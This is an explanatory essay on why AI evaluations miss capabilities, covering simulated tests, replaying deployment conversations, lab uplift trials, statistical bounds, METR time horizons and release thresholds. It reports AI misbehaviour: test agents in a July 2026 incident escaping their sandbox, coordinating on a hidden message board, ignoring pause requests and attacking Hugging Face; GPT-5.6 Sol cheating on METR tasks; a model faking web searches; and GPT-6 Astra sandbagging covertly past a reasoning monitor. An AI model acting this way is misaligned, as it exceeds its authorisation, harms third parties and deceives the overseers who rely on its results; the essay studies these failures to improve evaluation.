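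Other users get more out of a model than the testers did, sometimes just by being patient. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests miss what happens as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard. In one of its examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the answers, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This mainly tests whether the model's refusals hold, which is a matter of propensity more than capability. The simulated user is also still based on someone's assumptions about how people behave.

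### Live environments

Testers usually work with a simplified copy of the setting where the model will be used. Nubank, a digital bank, tests new versions of its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers meet them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that tools that only look up information may be real, but tools that would change something return invented responses. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. It could not show how the bank's own systems would respond, how long they would take, or what a change to a customer's account would lead to, because no account was changed.

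Some tests of dangerous abilities use simulated networks, such as AISI's cyber ranges, which contain mostly what their builders thought to include. Real networks also have old mistakes, forgotten software and sometimes people watching for intruders, so a model may do better or worse in real use than in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

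### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and entered a live one. The company was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, which ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model built only for internal research. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

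The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and on 11 July began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

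These figures are approximate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, and they did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the activity.

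METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they continued because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the campaign did not improve their scores.

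The agents broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. The ExploitGym benchmark had no way to record this, so someone who saw only its results would have learned nothing about the attack.

An assessment of one agent could still have shown, for example, how well it finds flaws, whether it keeps going when a task looks impossible, and whether it strays outside its task. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure and found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs in ChatGPT's usual harness with its usual instructions. That is good news about the models' propensity to break in, but it is no evidence that they are less able to do so in a different set-up.

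An early warning also came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or did not grasp why it mattered. An observation that fits none of the expected categories is easy for others to overlook.

A test of one agent could not have shown what hundreds would manage together. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the others. OpenAI likewise judges that pooling work and computing power took the agents well beyond what an individual agent might achieve.

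A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an attack requires *k* separate discoveries, and each agent has a probability *p* of making any particular one. A lone agent makes all of them with probability *p*^*k*. If *n* agents share everything they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its probability of success is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task requires five discoveries and an agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A lone agent would succeed once in ten billion attempts, while a group of 700 agents that share their discoveries would succeed more than 99% of the time. If the 700 worked separately, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about one in 14 million. Testers normally gather data from repeated attempts by isolated agents, so they can miss almost all of what a group could do.

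Real groups will usually do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes that discoveries are independent and that every agent can use them immediately. In July, agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part. We also cannot infer from the number of agents how much the sharing added. To measure that, testers would have to compare agents that communicate with the same number of isolated agents, giving both groups the same total token budget. Anka Reuel, who works on AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the results. Comparing the two groups would probably require many repetitions, each with hundreds of agents.

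### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can rely less on imagination if they take test tasks from their users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with a method called Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, after software had removed identifying details, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply.

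An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any it finds to the known ones, fixes a grading procedure for each, and counts how often each occurs. After the release, it applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and checks its predictions. In symbols, the prediction is

*r*(*X*) ≈ *r*(*X* → *Y*)

Here *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the share of replies that show a given misbehaviour when the new model *X* continues conversations recorded with the older model *Y*. The left side, *r*(*X*), is the share after *X*'s release. The team measures error by dividing the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller, so predicting either half or double the true rate is an error of a factor of two.

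The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The team analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

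The team compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison includes only content that OpenAI disallows, because the collection has no prompts for the other categories. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Challenging Prompts was correct in 54%, hardly better than chance. Across all categories, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

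The simulation did not forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than a simpler method, which assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The team had registered in advance the hypothesis that it would. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than the simpler method in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

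The one important new misbehaviour in the period was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had carried out a search. No one had listed this behaviour beforehand. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, so the method could have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team found it in hindsight.

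Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, according to the team's breakdown.

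Tools are the main obstacle to a better match. When the new model tries to read a file or call an outside service, the simulation must supply a response. Reconstructing the state of every file and service is often impractical, and giving the unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's programming agent. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of real responses and read-only access to some services. A further model, tasked with telling the real records from the simulated ones, mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this help for the simulating model, the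 figure was 11.6%.

Outside evaluators can also use the method, even though they have no access to OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which still allows a rough forecast. Because the prompts come from real users, the tested model is much less likely to recognise them as a test.

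Rare events remain hard to find, since a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Apart from the separate trial with OpenAI's employees, the study also left out business accounts, programming agents, conversations with attached files, and customers who connect their own software to the model. Many of the more worrying uses probably fall into these groups.

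Deployment Simulation has a more basic limit. It estimates a model's propensity to misbehave when people ask for the kinds of things they already ask for. People adapt their requests to what a model can do, and few will give a week-long project to one that loses track after an hour. When a new model can do the whole project, the old conversations contain hardly any requests that would reveal that ability. Replaying ordinary chats one at a time also would not have shown what 700 communicating agents could do to Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

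### When written tests overstate a model's usefulness

Conversations also do not show what people managed to do with the answers. Finding out requires watching them try, which Hong and colleagues did between June and August 2025 in the largest study of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

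The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, beginning with measuring small amounts of liquid accurately. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

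Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that is far from statistically significant. Yet the same generation of models had done well on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices with AI had also done very well in Zhang's study, which used written tasks and gave some participants up to 13 hours to work on them. They were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

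| Task | Success or accuracy with AI, relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written biology tasks (Zhang) | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| "Typical" laboratory task, estimated from all five (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two studies had different participants and measures of success, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the written result would have expected much more help in the laboratory than the trial found.

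The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their estimate for a typical task, calculated after they saw the results, suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

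The gap may exist because the participants lacked the practical skill that comes from laboratory work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

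The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task to see how much the bad advice mattered. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so poor manual skill appeared to be the main problem.

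But many of the 56 had requested the wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a workable plan in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate in the hands-on part from about 21% to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, their analysis suggests that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and that a model that gave better advice could make more of a difference.

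Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in earlier models and cope better with poorly written prompts. A new trial could plausibly show a larger effect, but better answers to the questions participants asked in 2025 do not necessarily lead to more successful experiments. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

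The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more reason for concern. It found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. But planning is only part of the work, and the novices' laboratory success is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some people in Hong's trial succeeded with only the internet. AISI itself warns in the report that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a PhD can give.

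Hong's trial may be a poor guide to real attacks in other ways. It left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make an attack harder. But an attacker might take longer than the trial's eight weeks, or work with people who already have some of the skills. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

Testers are trying to make written tests more like laboratory work, which is cheaper than running more trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. It argues that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such a test can show whether a model reads a messy image correctly, but not whether a novice would take a usable one.

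Only a trial with people can answer that question, and trials are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. An outside evaluator with two weeks before a release would have time to run only about a quarter of that trial's sessions.

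## What can be inferred about capability that was not observed

Even a long test covers only a tiny part of what a model will do after release. A developer might run 10,000 attempts at a dangerous task before customers use the model hundreds of millions of times. Several statistical methods help estimate what the test missed, but they all depend on the test being a fair sample of later use.

### What a run of failures rules out

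The 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* independent failures is the highest success rate *p* at which that many failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). Because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3.

| Failed attempts | 3/*n* | Exact upper limit | Successes this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
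| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | about 26 million |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | about 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | about 30,000 |

If a model fails a task in 10,000 consecutive test attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit still allows about 30,000 successes in 100 million uses after release. The true number may well be zero. But to lower that limit to one success, testers would need 300 million consecutive failed attempts, three times the number of uses they were trying to predict.

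The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Testers may reach 10,000 by trying each of 100 tasks 100 times. If a model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add nothing, and the limit for new tasks of the same kind is 3% instead of 0.03%. Real models fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

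A few successes in a small number of attempts also leave a wide range of plausible success rates. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 6.7% to 65.2%. A model with a 6.7% success rate would succeed three or more times in 10 attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65.2% success rate would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26.2% to 87.8%. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so these attempts alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

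That uncertainty may not matter much for a release decision. Even at a 6.7% success rate, an attacker who could make 11 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

The 3/*n* rule applies to a task that testers have already thought of. To estimate how often a model will do something of a kind they have never seen, they can borrow a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

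*N*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

In this invented example, testers let a model explore freely and record 40 harmful things it manages to do:

| Ability | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a web server | 14 |
| Writing a convincing phishing email | 11 |
| Guessing a password from personal details | 7 |
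| Switching off a security log | 3 |
| Hiding data in an image | 2 |
| Cloning a voice | 1 |
| Forging a bank letter | 1 |
| Faking an identity card | 1 |

Three abilities appear only once in the 40 observations, so the estimate is 3/40, or 7.5%. Single observations matter because if any one of the 40 had come last, it would have been new to the testers only if no other observation showed the same ability, which is true of three of them.

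With so few observations, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen abilities are, or how many there are. The 7.5% could come from one fairly common ability or thousands of rare ones.

The estimate also depends on how the testers sort their observations. If they group the voice, the letter and the identity card under "impersonation", no ability appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed. Testers who keep returning to an interesting discovery also lower the estimate, because they record the same ability many times, but this doesn't make unseen abilities any rarer.

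### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A simple count treats all failures alike, even if the model came much closer to succeeding in some than in others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than it did in testing.

They start by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour in question. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. Most of the risk after release usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method looks only at the ten highest in the test. It converts each probability *p* to a score:

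ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

It then compares each score with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the larger number of queries they expect after release.

In practice, if *p* is written as 10^(−*x*), then *x* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The factor in this invented example is one half:

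| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If testers collected a single answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would probably see only refusals. With the forecast, they can predict that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that works once in ten tries.

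Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

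The average error over all these settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

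Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's output with little compute. Real users can get the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce the key word more than half the time.

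The experiments mainly measured how often trained refusals fail, which reflects propensity more than capability. In principle, the method could also forecast how often a model will succeed at a hard task, but the measurements would be expensive. Finding that an agent solves a hacking task once in 10,000 attempts takes at least 10,000 attempts, or about $100,000 at $10 each.

The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at that scale, but checking this was too expensive.

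### Why the test has to resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of real uses, so a larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may take up new uses as its abilities grow.

The 3/*n* limit can be wrong if the people who use a model after release differ from those who tested it. Suppose 10,000 beginners each try once to get a model to carry out an attack, and all fail. This gives an upper limit of 30,000 successes in 100 million uses. After release, one use in 1,000 comes from an expert, and experts succeed half the time. In 100 million uses, experts would then account for 100,000 uses and 50,000 successes, well above the limit. If the test had included the same proportion of experts, they would have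 made about ten of the 10,000 attempts, with about five expected successes.

Failed attempts with one set of tools may reveal little about what a model can do with another, because they may all have failed for the same reason. For example, if the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning, even 10,000 failures give almost no information about how the model would perform with a scaffold that keeps it.

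Once the developer trains the model further, the earlier attempts are results from a different model. The new version has made no attempts (*n* = 0), so its success rate could be anything up to 100%. The developer can still argue that the new version closely resembles the old one, but needs separate evidence for this.

A test's overall score also depends on its mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed different kinds of work in the company's research without help. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models. A test with four monitoring tasks for every coding task would give a score of 68%, while a user with the opposite mix would see a success rate of 36%.

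Benchmarks can overstate what a model achieves in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of OpenAI's internal research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The task length projected from benchmark scores is 33 times that.

I don't think that whole gap reflects a difference in capability. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index, and METR measures task length by how long a task takes people who are new to it. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Real assignments are also less clearly defined than test tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A developer who wants to know how much a model will speed up research should therefore give more weight to the internal records. Those records are less useful for ruling out a dangerous ability, because an attacker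 may be able to choose a target that suits the model.

Replaying users' earlier conversations, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, makes a test more like real use, but the test cannot include requests that people have not yet thought of making.

### Tests that are too easy

A run of failures gives an upper limit on a model's success rate, while a run of successes gives only a lower limit. If a model solves all five of the hardest tasks in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on such tasks is at least 55%, and it could be 100%. The result does not show how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed. An argument that a model lacks a capability needs an upper limit, so the test must include tasks that the model cannot do.

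METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR can locate it only if it has both shorter and longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The many short tasks in the set hardly help, since a good record on five-minute tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks that take two days.

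The human times for the longest tasks are also less reliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, more often had to estimate these times rather than measure them. When there are only a few such tasks, an error in the human time for one of them can noticeably shift the result.

METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the model to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Because the interval extends down to 8.5 hours, "at least 16 hours" was not a firm minimum.

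In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of the test only at a 50% success rate. He argues that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at an 80% success rate. Naam gives the model's time horizon at 80% as about four hours.

A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can try again after a failure and needs only one success, though Marcus is right that it is a low standard for an employer who needs dependable work. A well-measured 80% horizon therefore does little to rule out misuse.

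METR publishes no time horizon for a 99% success rate, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 3/*n* rule also applies to failures, so it takes about 300 successes without a failure to show that a model is at least 99% reliable.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's capability depended mostly on how the evaluators scored cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

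| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by only about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than twentyfold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

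In a hypothetical test, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the testers leave out the tasks on which it cheated.

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated depends on an assumption about what it would have done if it could not cheat. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which is too pessimistic if it cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes credits the model with honest solutions it never produced. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is probably too generous if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it. In METR's data, leaving these attempts out also removed all the results for several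 of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate.

The safest remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, but this takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole. METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. A clearer instruction could therefore change the measured time horizon without changing the model's ability.

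Even without a robust figure, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Those are reasonable grounds, but the trend would be a poor guide if a model had made an unusual leap, which is when direct measurement matters most.

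METR was partly reassured that the model cheated openly. OpenAI had also caught and reported incidents in which the model hid its misbehaviour, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers would have recognised any success, so a count of zero is much weaker evidence when the model may be hiding what they are trying to count.

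### METR's newer and longer tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's tests with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and with tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

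Longer tasks raise the limit of what the test can measure, but they make it harder to establish how long a person would need. Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the results. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. By the 3/*n* rule, how much that rules out depends on how many designs the models submitted. If there were ten, up to about a quarter of the designs the models produce could still be useful.

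## How release decisions allow for incomplete assessments

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when tests leave its abilities very uncertain. It can allow for this uncertainty by adding safeguards while the model's measured abilities are still well below the level it considers dangerous, by treating an unresolved doubt as a danger, by limiting who may use the model, or by testing again later.

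### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the score at which a developer adds safeguards and the score it considers dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

Developers can calculate part of the margin. If a model's success rate rises by *b* percentage points with each tenfold increase in the token budget, and attackers may spend *r* times as many tokens as the testers did, the margin for tokens is *b* log₁₀ *r*. In an invented example, a developer considers a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks dangerous, *b* is 12, and attackers may spend 100 times the test budget, so the margin for tokens is 24 points. If earlier models also gained 10 points from scaffolds written in the year after release,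 the developer should add safeguards once the success rate in testing reaches 26% (60 − 24 − 10). Even that threshold may be too high, because a better scaffold can also make the extra tokens more useful.

This only works for gaps that testers can estimate from experience. If nobody tested a use, there is no score to add a margin to. Sandbagging is also hard to allow for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra was told to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor had caught nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following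 instructions, the result is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. A margin of 16 points would have covered the drop, but a model trying to mislead its testers could underperform by more.

### Treating "cannot rule out" as a crossed threshold

Under an ordinary threshold rule, a developer adds safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Weak tests then make release easier because they find less. A "cannot rule out" rule reverses this by requiring the safeguards unless the developer has good evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

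The case for the rule depends on the costs. If safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a harm *H* from a dangerous model, they are worth adding when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *C*/*H*. If the harm is 100 times as large as the cost, any probability above 1% is enough. Few assessments of a leading model could bring the probability below that, so a developer that applied the rule literally could rarely rule out a danger. In practice, it has to judge which doubts are serious.

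The rule does not require an estimate of how much the tests missed, so it can work whether they fell short because of a poor scaffold, a small token budget or sandbagging. It does not protect against a capability that nobody suspects.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to restricted release

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, so a doubt about Astra had consequences long before customers could use the model.

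A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company tightened network access and the protection of the model's files, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

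On 18 August, OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have moved the threshold to suit the model, which a company could do if it rewrites its rules during an assessment. It gave the same two conditions on 7 August and on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

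Benchmarks provided part of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. But its training data may have included some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test.

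OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They gave it a goal, source code, common tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents, but no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It had a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

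An outside test gave a less clear answer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both conditions for Critical involve hardened systems, so a developer with only Irregular's results could have argued that Astra did not reach Critical. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may explain part of the difference, and the two teams may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI describes successful expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system, which is fewer than the "many" systems in its definition, so it also had to extrapolate to reach its conclusion.

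OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend them to vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that require writing an attack to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic similarly released one model in two forms on 1 September and gave the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

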